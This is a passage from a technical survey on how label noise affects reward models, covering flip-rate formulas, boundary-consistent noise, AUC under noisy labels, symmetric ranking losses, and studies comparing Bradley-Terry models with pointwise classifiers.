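Stopping training early may keep a model from learning rare but correct patterns, which, like wrong labels, take longer to learn. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models readily generalised to pairs in which the better reply complied with the request, but had to memorise those in which the better reply was a refusal and many in which it was very short. During training, a correct preference for a refusal can therefore look just like a wrong label.

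## When does the order of examples survive label noise?

Early stopping and repeated labels keep a model from memorising individual errors, but they cannot remove errors that recur. Given enough data, a model trained on noisy labels learns how often annotators mark each kind of output as acceptable, rightly or wrongly. A developer may use the model's scores to decide whether an output clears a threshold, or only to tell which of two outputs is better. The same noise can make the scores unreliable for one of these uses but not the other.

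### From the true probability to the observed one

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the true label of output $x$ is "acceptable", and $\tilde p(x)$ the probability that the recorded label is. As before, $\mu(x)$ is the chance that a positive label turns negative, and $\nu(x)$ the chance of the reverse. A recorded "acceptable" can come about in two ways. Either the true label is positive and survives, which has probability $(1-\mu)\,p$, or the true label is negative and flips, which has probability $\nu\,(1-p)$. Together these give the formula from the first section, arranged differently:

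$$\tilde p(x) = (1-\mu(x))\,p(x) + \nu(x)\,(1-p(x)).$$

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) base their analysis in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* on this formula. They let $p(x)$ take any value between 0 and 1, so the analysis covers ambiguous outputs and treats label noise as uncertainty added to that ambiguity. They also assume that $\mu + \nu$ is below 1 for every output. If the two rates summed to 1, $\tilde p$ would equal $\nu$ whatever the true probability was, and the labels would carry no information about that output.

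### Only the threshold of one half stays in place

Suppose the flip rate depends on the output but not on its true label, so that $\mu(x) = \nu(x) = \eta(x)$, and suppose it is always below one half. The formula then becomes

$$\tilde p(x) - \tfrac12 = (1-2\eta(x))\left(p(x) - \tfrac12\right).$$

Noise of this kind moves every probability towards one half but never across it. The best yes-or-no verdict for the noisy labels is therefore also the best verdict for the true ones, even if the flip rate varies widely between outputs.

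Label noise shifts every threshold except 0.5. Menon and colleagues show that the true probability $p(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$ exactly when the observed probability $\tilde p(x)$ exceeds $t + \eta(x)(1-2t)$. With a flip rate of 0.2, a threshold of 0.8 becomes 0.68. An output whose true probability of being acceptable is 0.85 has an observed probability of $0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.71$, so a developer who still accepts only outputs above 0.8 would wrongly reject it. It still ranks above an output with a true probability of 0.6, whose observed probability is 0.56.

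The damage is greatest at extreme thresholds. Consider a safety filter that should block any output with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If 20% of its training labels are flipped, even a plainly harmless output has a 20% chance of being labeled harmful, so the filter blocks everything. Raising the threshold to 26% would fix this, but only if the developer knew the flip rate and it were the same for every output. If the rate varies, each output needs its own threshold.

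When the flip rate differs by class, a true probability of one half no longer gives an observed probability of one half. The language model described earlier that checked MATH-500 answers accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If those rates were the same for every answer, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct would be accepted with probability $0.336 + 0.502\,p$. A true probability of one half would become 0.587, and an answer with only a 40% chance of being correct would have an observed probability of 0.54 and pass a threshold of one half. The order of the answers would not change, because the observed probability rises with $p$. In a more extreme case, if annotators rejected 60% of the acceptable outputs and accepted 10% of the unacceptable ones, all observed probabilities would lie between 0.1 and 0.4. A classifier with a threshold of one half would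 then reject every output, even though ranking by the same scores would be perfect.

When the flip rate doesn't depend on the true label, Menon and colleagues also bound a classifier's excess error, which is its error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. The excess error on true labels is at most $1/(1-2\eta_{\max})$ times the excess error on noisy ones, where $\eta_{\max}$ is the highest flip rate. The bound from Ghosh and colleagues applies the same factor to the lowest achievable loss, which may be well above zero however much data there is, whereas excess error can shrink to zero as the data grow. The bound from Menon and colleagues also doesn't require a symmetric loss, so it covers cross-entropy as long as the model is flexible enough to find the best classifier for the noisy labels.

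### Boundary-consistent noise

A ranking can survive flip rates that vary between outputs, but only if they vary in the right way. Menon and colleagues give three conditions, which together define boundary-consistent noise:

1. Both flip rates depend on the output only through some score $s(x)$, and an output with a higher true probability always has a higher $s$.
2. Both flip rates rise or stay level as the true probability climbs to one half, and fall or stay level beyond it.
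3. The difference $\mu - \nu$ never increases as $s$ rises.

If the two flip rates are equal, the third condition holds automatically. The observed distance from one half is then the true distance multiplied by $1-2\eta$. As the true distance grows, the flip rate doesn't increase, so the observed distance grows too. Outputs on opposite sides of one half also stay on opposite sides, so the order survives.

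The third condition matters when the flip rates differ. Suppose annotators never reject an acceptable output, and they accept 40% of unacceptable outputs when the true probability of being acceptable is 0.5 or less, but none when it is higher. This meets the first two conditions. But an output with a true probability of 0.5 then has an observed probability of 0.7, so it ranks above an output that stays at 0.6.

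Gao and colleagues simulated an annotator who meets all three conditions and errs more often the closer two replies are in quality. These errors add information. Perfect labels would show only which reply is better, whereas the error rate of noisy labels shows how much better it is, because a pair with a 5% error rate must have a wider gap in quality than one with a 27% error rate. A model needs many labels on similar pairs to learn the size of the gap.

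The usual measure of a ranking is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Any score that rises with the true probability has the highest possible AUC. Boundary-consistent noise keeps the order of the probabilities, so the best ranking for the noisy labels is also best for the true ones. Menon and colleagues conclude that maximising AUC on noisy labels is consistent, meaning that the resulting AUC on true labels approaches the best possible as the data grow.

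This result is about the probabilities and doesn't depend on training with pairs, so an absolute penalty can rank as well as a relative one in the large-sample limit. The score that minimizes cross-entropy on noisy labels is $\log(\tilde p/(1-\tilde p))$, which rises with $\tilde p$ and so puts outputs in the same order. Menon and colleagues prove a similar result for the Isotron, an algorithm that fits single labels. It alternates between choosing a weight for each feature and fitting a non-decreasing curve from the weighted sum to a probability. With enough data, its ranking becomes optimal under boundary-consistent noise if the true probability rises with some weighted sum of the features.

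One experiment compared the Isotron with ridge regression, a standard linear method, on images of handwritten sixes and sevens. It flipped labels most often near the boundary and measured accuracy on clean labels. When 30% of the labels were wrong, the Isotron scored 95.7% and ridge regression scored 94.5%. When 45% were wrong, they scored 80.9% and 68.7%. Both methods used single labels, and both withstood a good deal of noise when the errors were concentrated near the boundary.

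### When the order reverses

Suppose one output has a true probability of 0.85 and a flip rate of 0.4, while another has a true probability of 0.7 and a flip rate of 0.05. Their observed probabilities are

$$0.6 \times 0.85 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.57 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.68,$$

so the worse output ranks higher. With the second flip rate fixed at 0.05, the order reverses once the first exceeds about 0.24. Yet both outputs remain above one half, so a yes-or-no classifier with that threshold still gives the right verdict on each. This is the opposite of the common claim, because here the absolute judgement survives the noise and the relative one doesn't.

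Menon and colleagues give a case in which the flip rate grows with the true probability $p$, at $\eta = p/2$. An output with a true probability of 0.75 then has an observed probability of 0.56, and one at 0.95 has 0.52, so the noise reverses their order.

Automatic checkers can produce reversals like these. VERL, one of the rule-based checkers discussed earlier, accepted 92% of correct answers on the Math data set but only 35% on the general science questions of WebInstruct-Verified, and it accepted almost no wrong answers on average. A critic trained on its labels for both data sets would learn an acceptance probability of about 0.35 for a science answer that is certainly correct, but about 0.46 for a mathematics answer with an even chance of being correct. Comparing only answers to the same question removes this difference between subjects, but it doesn't help when the checker accepts one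 correct answer and rejects another written in different notation.

### Pairs built from noisy yes-or-no labels

Developers can train a model for AUC directly, even with yes-or-no labels. They pair each output annotators accepted with each one they rejected, and train the model to score the accepted one higher. Suppose that half of all outputs are truly acceptable and 20% of labels are flipped at random. Then 80% of the accepted outputs are truly acceptable, and 80% of the rejected ones are truly unacceptable. A pair therefore has the right order with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ and the reverse order with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$. In the remaining 32% of pairs, both outputs belong to the same true class.

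The same-class pairs point in arbitrary directions, so on average any ranking agrees with half of them. If a model's true AUC is $A$, its AUC on the noisy labels is

$$0.64\,A + 0.04\,(1-A) + 0.32 \times \tfrac12 = 0.2 + 0.6\,A.$$

A perfect ranking would score an AUC of 0.80 on these labels, and one with a true AUC of 0.9 would score 0.74. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization*, prove more generally that if a share $e_+$ of the recorded positives and a share $e_-$ of the recorded negatives are wrong, the noisy AUC is $aA + (1-a)/2$, where $A$ is the true AUC and $a = 1 - e_+ - e_-$. As long as $a$ is above zero, the ranking with the best noisy AUC also has the best true AUC.

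The developer doesn't need to know either error share. By contrast, minimising the ordinary error rate in this setting requires both error shares and the balance of classes in the data on which the classifier will be used, as Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021) explain in *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*. The error shares generally can't be determined from noisy labels alone. The AUC result assumes that mislabelled outputs are typical of their true class. If annotators mostly mislabel one kind of output, the order can reverse, as above.

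The 32% of uninformative pairs offset the drop from 20% wrong labels to 4% reversed pairs. In the same example, a classifier with a true accuracy of $A$ would have a measured accuracy of $0.8A + 0.2(1-A) = 0.2 + 0.6A$. Pairing the labels adds no information, but it removes the threshold that noise could move, which matters when the flip rates differ by class or the classes are unbalanced.

Imbalance also weakens the signal from pairs. If 90% of outputs are truly acceptable and 20% of labels are flipped, most of the recorded rejections are mistakes. Only 30% of the pairs have the right order, 2% have the reverse, and 68% are uninformative. The factor $a$ drops from 0.6 to 0.28.

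When an annotator compares two replies directly and picks the wrong one 20% of the time, 20% of the pairs are reversed, not 4%. Most reward models learn from such comparisons, so the 64/4/32 split doesn't describe their training data.

### Symmetric losses and the logistic ranking loss

The results for AUC count misordered pairs, but a count has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth loss of the gap between two scores. In their 2019 paper, Charoenphakdee and colleagues work out what noise does to the expected loss. Let $R$ be the expected loss over pairs of one true positive and one true negative, and let $S(d) = \ell(d) + \ell(-d)$ be the sum of the losses for a gap of $d$ and for the opposite gap. In the example with balanced classes and 20% flips, their formula gives

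$$\tilde R = 0.6\,R + 0.04\,\overline{S}_{+-} + 0.08\,\overline{S}_{++} + 0.08\,\overline{S}_{--},$$

where the bars denote averages over pairs with one output from each true class, pairs of two positives and pairs of two negatives. For a symmetric loss, $S$ is a constant $C$ and the formula reduces to $\tilde R = 0.6R + 0.2C$. Whichever model minimises the noisy loss then also minimises the clean one.

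The usual ranking loss, $-\log\sigma(d)$, has the same logistic form as cross-entropy and the Bradley-Terry loss, so it is not symmetric either. Its sum $S$ grows with the size of the gap, so the three extra terms grow whenever any two scores move apart. Minimizing them pulls all scores together, including those of true positives and true negatives, and the model with the lowest noisy loss may differ from the one with the lowest clean loss.

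A flexible enough model still preserves the order whenever the observed probabilities do. The logistic ranking loss is lowest when the gap between two outputs' scores equals the difference between their values of $\log(\tilde p/(1-\tilde p))$. For the outputs with true probabilities of 0.85 and 0.6, that gap is 1.33 with clean labels and 0.65 when 20% of labels are flipped. The noise cuts the gap by about half but doesn't change its sign. The lack of symmetry becomes a problem when the model cannot fit these gaps, as with a single linear layer, or when there is too little data to estimate them.

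A symmetric loss alone also does not protect a restricted model from label noise. Menon and colleagues analyze the unhinged loss for a linear model when flip rates vary between outputs. Each output contributes to the best weights in proportion to $1-2\eta(x)$, so outputs with noisier labels count for less, and the weights generally differ from those for clean labels.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to reward models trained on comparisons. The extension relies on the fact that swapping the two replies in a pair also swaps the label. Suppose an annotator is always right when the better reply comes first, but picks the first reply 40% of the time when the better one comes second. If the replies appear in random order, the expected loss is the same as with a uniform flip rate of 20%, so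 a symmetric loss has the same best solution as on clean labels. Single labels lack this symmetry, so flip rates that differ by class move their threshold.

Nishimori and colleagues also mention an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's replies to those of an older model, regardless of quality. Random order doesn't make this error uniform, because the error depends on which system wrote the reply, and a reward model may be able to detect that from the text. If it can, it would learn the annotator's preference for GPT-4 as though it were quality.

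They also prove a theorem about RLHF, which usually trains a language model to maximise the reward model's scores minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model. If the reward model puts every pair of replies in the right order, the model that maximises this objective has a higher average true reward than the original, even if the sizes of the scores are wrong. The theorem doesn't guarantee the largest possible improvement.

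### Limited data

These guarantees don't prevent memorisation. In the earlier example of ten near-identical outputs, of which annotators accepted six and rejected four, matching each accepted output with each rejected one gives 24 pairs. A large network could order all 24 to fit the labels and reach a training AUC of 1, although the outputs hardly differ. The pairs also aren't independent evidence. In a set of 500 accepted and 500 rejected outputs, one wrong label affects 500 pairs.

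Xie and colleagues prove a bound on the excess AUC error from a finite sample, for a class of kernel models. The bound is proportional to $1/a$ and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. Matching the bound for clean labels therefore takes about 2.8 times as many labels when 20% of the labels in each class are wrong, and 25 times as many when 40% are.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested several ranking losses on data sets with 500 recorded positives and 500 recorded negatives. In the noisiest condition, 35% of the recorded positives and 45% of the recorded negatives were wrong. The model was a network with one hidden layer. The AUC figures below, in per cent, are averages of 20 runs on clean test data. The sigmoid loss applies the previous section's absolute error to the gap between two scores. The savage loss is bounded but not symmetric.

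| Data set | Sigmoid (symmetric) | Unhinged (symmetric) | Logistic | Savage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spambase | 86.0 | 90.9 | 79.2 | 80.1 |
| waveform | 90.9 | 91.7 | 82.3 | 80.1 |
| twonorm | 98.0 | 99.6 | 88.3 | 82.7 |
| mushroom | 97.8 | 97.2 | 89.0 | 88.1 |

With clean labels, the losses did not differ significantly. Under heavy noise, the symmetric losses did better by 6 to 17 points. The savage loss is bounded but did poorly, which suggests that bounding the loss is not enough. But symmetry didn't stop overfitting in larger networks. On CIFAR-10 images, the AUC of a convolutional network trained with the sigmoid loss fell as training went on, though more slowly than with most of the other losses.

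The advantage of symmetric losses is also less consistent in larger networks. Xie and colleagues trained convolutional networks to separate animals from other objects with 40% of the labels wrong in both classes. On CIFAR-10, the hinge loss, which is not symmetric, reached an AUC of 88.2%, compared with 85.0% for the symmetric ramp loss and 71.6% for the unhinged loss. On CIFAR-100, the three losses reached 76.4%, 67.4% and 61.5%. The hinge loss is not guaranteed to give the best AUC even with clean labels and unlimited data, so choosing a loss based on the large-sample theory would have given a worse result here. With 20% of labels wrong, the hinge loss reached 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 85.4% on CIFAR-100, so added noise can lower AUC by several points in practice even when it leaves the ideal ranking unchanged.

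Their own remedy leaves out the accepted outputs with the lowest scores and the rejected outputs with the highest scores, since these are the most likely to be mislabeled. At 40% noise, it reached 89.5% on CIFAR-10 and 76.5% on CIFAR-100, at best a small gain over the hinge loss. For a reward model, such a filter might also remove correct labels on rare patterns, such as preferences for a refusal.

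A model trained on pairs can also rank examples worse than one trained on single labels for reasons unrelated to label noise. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared cross-entropy with several ranking losses on ordinary data sets without added errors. The logistic ranking loss had a lower AUC than cross-entropy on 11 of 12 tasks. On the eight language tasks, which used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it trailed by 2 to 15 points. But the squared hinge loss beat cross-entropy on six of the 12 tasks and trailed by less than a point on the others.

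Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to badly misordered pairs. The logistic loss gives a severe misordering hardly more weight than a moderate one, and the gradients from different pairs can cancel out. Training with cross-entropy first often helped. On one task, judging whether a sentence follows from a passage, it raised the AUC of the logistic ranking loss from 77.8% to 83.1%, though cross-entropy alone reached 86.0%. A positive example can score far below a negative one only if at least one of them is well on the wrong side of zero. Cross-entropy gives that example a large loss, so penalizing individual scores can improve the ranking.

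The squared hinge loss avoids the problem because its gradient grows with the size of the misordering. This could be a weakness when labels are noisy, because a mislabeled pair would get the largest gradient when the model orders it correctly by a wide margin.

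## Are reward models trained on comparisons more robust than those trained on single labels?

The evidence so far doesn't show that reward models trained on comparisons are more robust. In the largest controlled test, Bradley-Terry models did better than pointwise classifiers when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as the error rate rose. The question also combines two choices: what to ask annotators and which loss to train with. A developer can convert either kind of label into the other before training. Some of the studies below change only the loss, and others also change what annotators are asked.

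### What a comparison removes and what it keeps

Suppose an annotator accepts a reply of quality $q$ with probability $\sigma(q-b)$, where $b$ is the annotator's strictness. A lenient annotator with $b=-1$ accepts a reply of quality 0 73% of the time, and a strict one with $b=1$ accepts it 27% of the time. If the data don't record who gave each label, a pointwise model can only treat this difference as noise. The result is worse if the strict annotator labeled most of the medical questions, because the model would then learn to score medical answers too low.

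In a comparison, the same annotator judges both replies, so $b$ cancels. Given replies of quality 1 and 0, the strict and the lenient annotator each pick the better one with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. Anything else that shifts the ratings of both replies equally also cancels, such as a hard prompt to which every answer is poor. Annotators also don't have to place a reply on a scale. A rater may not know whether a reply deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two replies is better (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

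Comparing two replies doesn't cancel errors that affect them differently. An annotator who likes long answers will favour the longer reply in a comparison just as in a rating, and an overlooked mistake still makes the wrong reply look better than it is. Comparisons also introduce an error that single labels cannot have, a preference for a reply based on whether it comes first or second.

Comparisons also leave differences of taste in the labels, where they can look like random choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that when annotators differ, pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the mix of preferences, and only rankings of three or more replies can. Suppose half of all annotators rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if annotators chose at random, but the full rankings show only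 two orders, while random ranking would produce all six.

### A near-tie can still produce an unlimited score gap

Like cross-entropy with a hard target, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, work out what this means for a language model trained on the scores. If everyone prefers reply $y$ to reply $y'$, the Bradley-Terry model can match that probability of 1 only with an infinite gap between the scores. If RLHF's penalty for moving away from the original model has strength $\tau$, the best solution satisfies

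$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)-r(y')}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the original model's probabilities and $r$ the scores. With an infinite gap, the trained model never produces $y'$, however strong the penalty.

Annotators' labels are often unanimous even though truly unanimous preferences may be rare. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% when there are few labels. For example, three annotators would all choose the more popular reply 51% of the time. With one label per pair, which is the usual case, the observed preference is always 0% or 100%, even when the true preference is 50%.

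Memorising a label can have a large effect on the trained model. If $\tau$ is 1 and the two replies start out equally likely, the correct reward gap for an 80% preference is 1.39, and the trained model produces the better reply four times as often as the other. If the reward model has memorised the label and predicts 99.9%, the gap is 6.9 and the ratio is 999 to 1. Raising a prediction from 99% to 99.9% widens the gap by as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

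Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that in practice developers regularise reward models, which keeps the scores finite, and that this underfitting protects the language model trained on those scores. Their warning applies mainly to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model and so loses that protection. They propose a loss with a finite target for the gap and test it on small artificial problems.

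*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that large scores cause trouble in reward models too. A reward model usually computes its score by multiplying the network's final internal vector by a fixed set of weights, so it can widen the gap between two replies' scores just by making the vectors longer. The paper finds that Bradley-Terry training spreads the lengths of these vectors excessively, and identifies this as the main reason the models do poorly on unfamiliar prompts and replies. Adding a penalty that keeps the scores in each training batch summing to about zero discourages extreme scores, and it raised accuracy on the harder tasks of RM-Bench, a test of reward models, by more than 5%. This result fits the concern about unlimited gaps, but it doesn't show that near-ties or wrong labels caused the extreme scores.

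### Comparisons converted into single labels

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) compared the two losses in more than 12,000 training runs. The prompts came from two public collections, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with roughly 42,000 training prompts each. Six language models wrote the replies: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, LLaMA 3 8B and a version of each further trained on demonstrations by GPT-4.

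The simulation used a strong existing reward model's scores as true quality. The simulated annotator picked the better of two replies with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap in quality and $\beta$ is the annotator's skill. Errors were therefore most common on pairs of similar quality, as in Gao and colleagues' simulation. Six values of $\beta$ gave overall error rates from 5% to 38%, and each noise test used 40,000 annotations.

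Sun and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model on these comparisons: a small neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss, the same network trained as a classifier, and a classifier built from decision trees. For the classifiers, they split each comparison into two examples, labeling the winner 1 and the loser 0. Because these pointwise labels came from comparisons, the experiment tests the loss and not the way people are asked for labels. It cannot show what would happen if annotators judged single replies, since those labels would also depend on how strict each annotator is.

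Converting comparisons into a separate win-or-loss label for each reply discards information. A mediocre reply gets a 1 if its opponent was poor and a 0 if its opponent was good, but the classifier isn't shown the opponent. It therefore estimates the chance that a reply beats a random opponent. Among replies to the same prompt, that chance rises with quality, so an ideal classifier still ranks them correctly.

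Sun and colleagues evaluated each reward model by using it to pick the best of 500 replies to each test prompt, then measured the true quality of the chosen replies, averaging over five runs. This test measures what developers care about when they select outputs, and its result depends only on how the model ranks replies to the same prompt.

Bradley-Terry models did better than classifiers when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. At 14% errors, the two were close or Bradley-Terry still led. At error rates of about 30% and above, the classifiers generally did better because their performance had dropped less. The classifiers also consistently did better in a separate test with 5,000 to 40,000 annotations, but that test used an error rate of 28 to 30%, so it is weak evidence of how the losses compare on large amounts of clean data.

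Real data may be close to the crossover. Neither loss would have a clear advantage at an error rate of about 11%, the rough estimate given earlier for MT-Bench. The classifier would do better on noisier datasets, if the simulation's results apply to them.

There are reasons to doubt that the study's results generalise. The reward models were three-layer networks that read fixed numerical summaries of each reply, produced by Gemma 2B, whereas developers normally train the whole language model. All runs used the same settings and stopped early when progress stalled, which limits memorisation. Every simulated error followed the boundary-consistent pattern, so the study doesn't cover annotators who reliably prefer length or tone to quality.

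### Why the classifiers may have coped better

Sun and colleagues offer an explanation after the fact. The probability that reply $i$ beats a particular reply $j$ varies more from case to case than the probability that $i$ beats a random opponent:

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(P(i \text{ beats } j)\big) = \operatorname{Var}\big(P(i \text{ wins})\big) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[\operatorname{Var}_j\big(P(i \text{ beats } j)\big)\big].$$

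The last term is never negative. They conclude that the classifier has a simpler target, which is easier to learn from noisy labels. This is a hypothesis, because their only evidence for it is the pattern it is meant to explain, and they never varied the spread of the target separately from the error rate.

The equation can also be read as showing that the classifier has noisier labels, although its target is simpler. Half of all labels are wins, so the variance of the labels is always 1/4. Any variance the target doesn't account for acts as noise. With a perfect annotator, a model that sees both replies could predict every label, leaving no noise. A classifier that sees one reply could predict only the share of opponents that reply beats. If that share is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its variance is 1/12, and the remaining 1/6 is noise.

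As annotators get worse, each response's probability of winning a comparison moves towards one half, whichever response it is compared with. The classifier ignores the other response, so it loses less information as this happens. That would explain why the Bradley-Terry models' lead shrinks, but not why the classifiers overtake them. The cancelling gradients that Chen and colleagues blamed for the logistic ranking loss's weak results might also contribute, though nobody has tested this on Sun and colleagues' data.

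### The choice of pairs can matter as much as the loss

Pairs that are close in quality are the most useful for learning the size of a score gap, but annotators also get them wrong most often. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, a Bradley-Terry network's score gaps approach the true ones as the data grow. Their bound on the remaining error contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is a preference probability. This factor is 4 for an even pair and 101 for a pair with a 99% preference, so lopsided pairs provide little information about the size of a gap.

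Reward data also contain little repetition to average out labelling mistakes, because each reply typically appears in only one comparison. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, 130 models shared over 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 for each. Ranking $N$ items by random comparisons requires a number of comparisons proportional to at least $N \log N$. Reward data usually have only $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ replies, so a reward model can learn only because replies resemble one another.

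Comparing replies to different prompts can produce clearer pairs. The longer version of the study, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), proves that this raises the average accuracy of the labels if the quality of replies to each prompt follows a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and annotators find pairs with wide gaps in quality easier to label. In the experiments, training on such pairs improved all three kinds of reward model.

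The gain from cross-prompt pairs depended on how similar the replies were. When Sun and colleagues built each pair from the two middle-ranked replies out of ten, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. When they used the best and worst of the ten, cross-prompt pairs made little difference. Randomly chosen replies were about as close in quality as the middle-ranked ones, so the difficult case is the normal one. However, the annotator was a program that used a single scale for all prompts. A person may not find it any easier to compare a poem with a tax calculation than to compare two replies to the same prompt.

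### Ratings and comparisons of the same replies

To test the effect of the question annotators are asked, as well as the effect of the loss, a study needs both kinds of label for the same replies. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators first rated each of two replies on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not choose a tie. Three to five people labelled most pairs.

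Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same language model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and tested them on RewardBench, which measures whether a reward model scores the better of two replies higher. The regression model learned to predict the average helpfulness rating by minimising squared error.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
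| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction only | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| The same, starting from the regression model | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 1.5 points lower than the regression model, and the whole gap came from the Chat-Hard and Safety categories. Most of the gap disappeared when the loss gave clear preferences more weight. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in them, including the strength of each preference. Absolute training did no worse than relative training here, but it used graded ratings with a squared error, while the common claim is about yes-or-no penalties.

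The study provides less evidence about robustness because its labels were unusually clean. For each pair, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preferences. They discarded the 10% of tasks on which even those three were far apart, and then the 22% of pairs whose average was close to zero. This removed most of the unclear cases from the Bradley-Terry training data, and they did not add errors to the labels in any run.

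Combining ratings and preferences gave the best result. The proposed explanation is that they hold different information, since annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Training on ratings alone also partly teaches a model to rank. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that lowering the squared error of individual scores lowers an upper bound on the error in pairwise predictions. If no score is off by more than $\varepsilon$, no gap between two scores is off by more than $2\varepsilon$, and since the logistic function's slope never exceeds 1/4, no preference probability is off by more than $\varepsilon/2$. Accurate pairwise predictions don't guarantee accurate scores, however, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the gaps unchanged.

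The range of a reward model's scores matters when developers need a threshold. The regression model's scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, while those of the best Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering training data by quality, and Bradley-Terry models for RLHF.

### Randomly flipped comparisons

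Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, flipped the labels of randomly chosen pairs and retrained two reward models. One was a standard Bradley-Terry model. The other, PaTaRM, is a language model that writes an assessment of a single reply against a list of criteria and ends with a score. It learns by reinforcement learning, and an assessment earns a reward if it scores the preferred reply above the rejected reply's average score, or the rejected reply below the preferred reply's average score.

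With 10 to 20% of labels flipped, the Bradley-Terry model's best score on RewardBench fell steadily, while PaTaRM's rose above its result with clean labels. With 50% flipped, the Bradley-Terry model dropped to chance, while PaTaRM fell at first and then partly recovered.

Both models learned from the same pairs, so this result does not show that single labels are more robust than comparisons. The models differ in almost everything else, including the kind of output, the training method and a preliminary round of training that PaTaRM received on written assessments. Labels that are right half the time contain no information about which reply is better, so the result at 50% must reflect what PaTaRM already knew rather than robust learning from the flipped labels. The language model it started from scored 78.1 on RewardBench before any of this training. Jian and colleagues similarly credit ranking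 ability that survives from the preliminary round.

The researchers suggest that mild noise helped PaTaRM by preventing it from relying on superficial patterns, but they did not test this. The performance of a generative model that compares two replies directly also collapsed at 50% noise, so writing out assessments is not enough to make a model robust.

### Single labels converted into comparisons

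Lian and colleagues converted labels in the opposite direction from Sun and colleagues. For SoliReward, their system for scoring generated videos, they asked annotators for pass-or-fail verdicts on single clips and trained on pairs built from the labeled clips.

Lian and colleagues argue that annotators can answer yes-or-no questions more consistently than they can compare clips or rate them on a five-point scale. Two clips made from the same prompt are often about equally good, so forcing a choice between them adds noise. A "tie" option doesn't solve this, because annotators then disagree about how close a tie has to be. Five-point scales have several unclear boundaries, such as the one between 3 and 4, and Lian and colleagues cite a video data set on which agreement in one trial was barely above chance (kappa below 0.1). A pass-or-fail question about a specific defect has only one boundary.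 In another project they cite, annotators answering yes-or-no checklists agreed about 89% of the time.

Lian and colleagues then paired passing clips with failing ones, often from different prompts, assuming that every pass is better than every fail. They never paired two failing clips, because one may be much worse than the other. They also paired passing clips with each other, using a target of one half to discourage large differences between their scores.

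A model trained with this pairwise loss reached 78.5% accuracy on held-out data, compared with 76.0% for one trained on the same verdicts with plain cross-entropy. Adding cross-entropy to the pairwise loss barely changed accuracy (78.3%), but it shrank the average score gap between good and bad clips from 3.72 to 2.97, and a video generator trained on the scores did worse. Lian and colleagues think cross-entropy pushes scores towards two clusters and so hides small differences in quality, which is plausible but untested. They did not vary the error rate in the verdicts.

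Lian and colleagues found that the relative loss worked better on labels collected one at a time, while Sun and colleagues found that the pointwise loss worked better on noisy labels collected in pairs. Both results can be right. One possible reason is that a pair made of one pass and one fail usually has a clear difference in quality, whereas Sun and colleagues' random pairs were often close in quality and often mislabelled. The studies also used different models, media and measures of success, which could explain the results too.

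### Do people judge pairs more reliably?

Which loss is more robust to labeling mistakes is a separate question from whether annotators make fewer mistakes on pairs. As the first section described, annotators agreed more on single verdicts in Lian and colleagues' study, but more on comparisons in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*.

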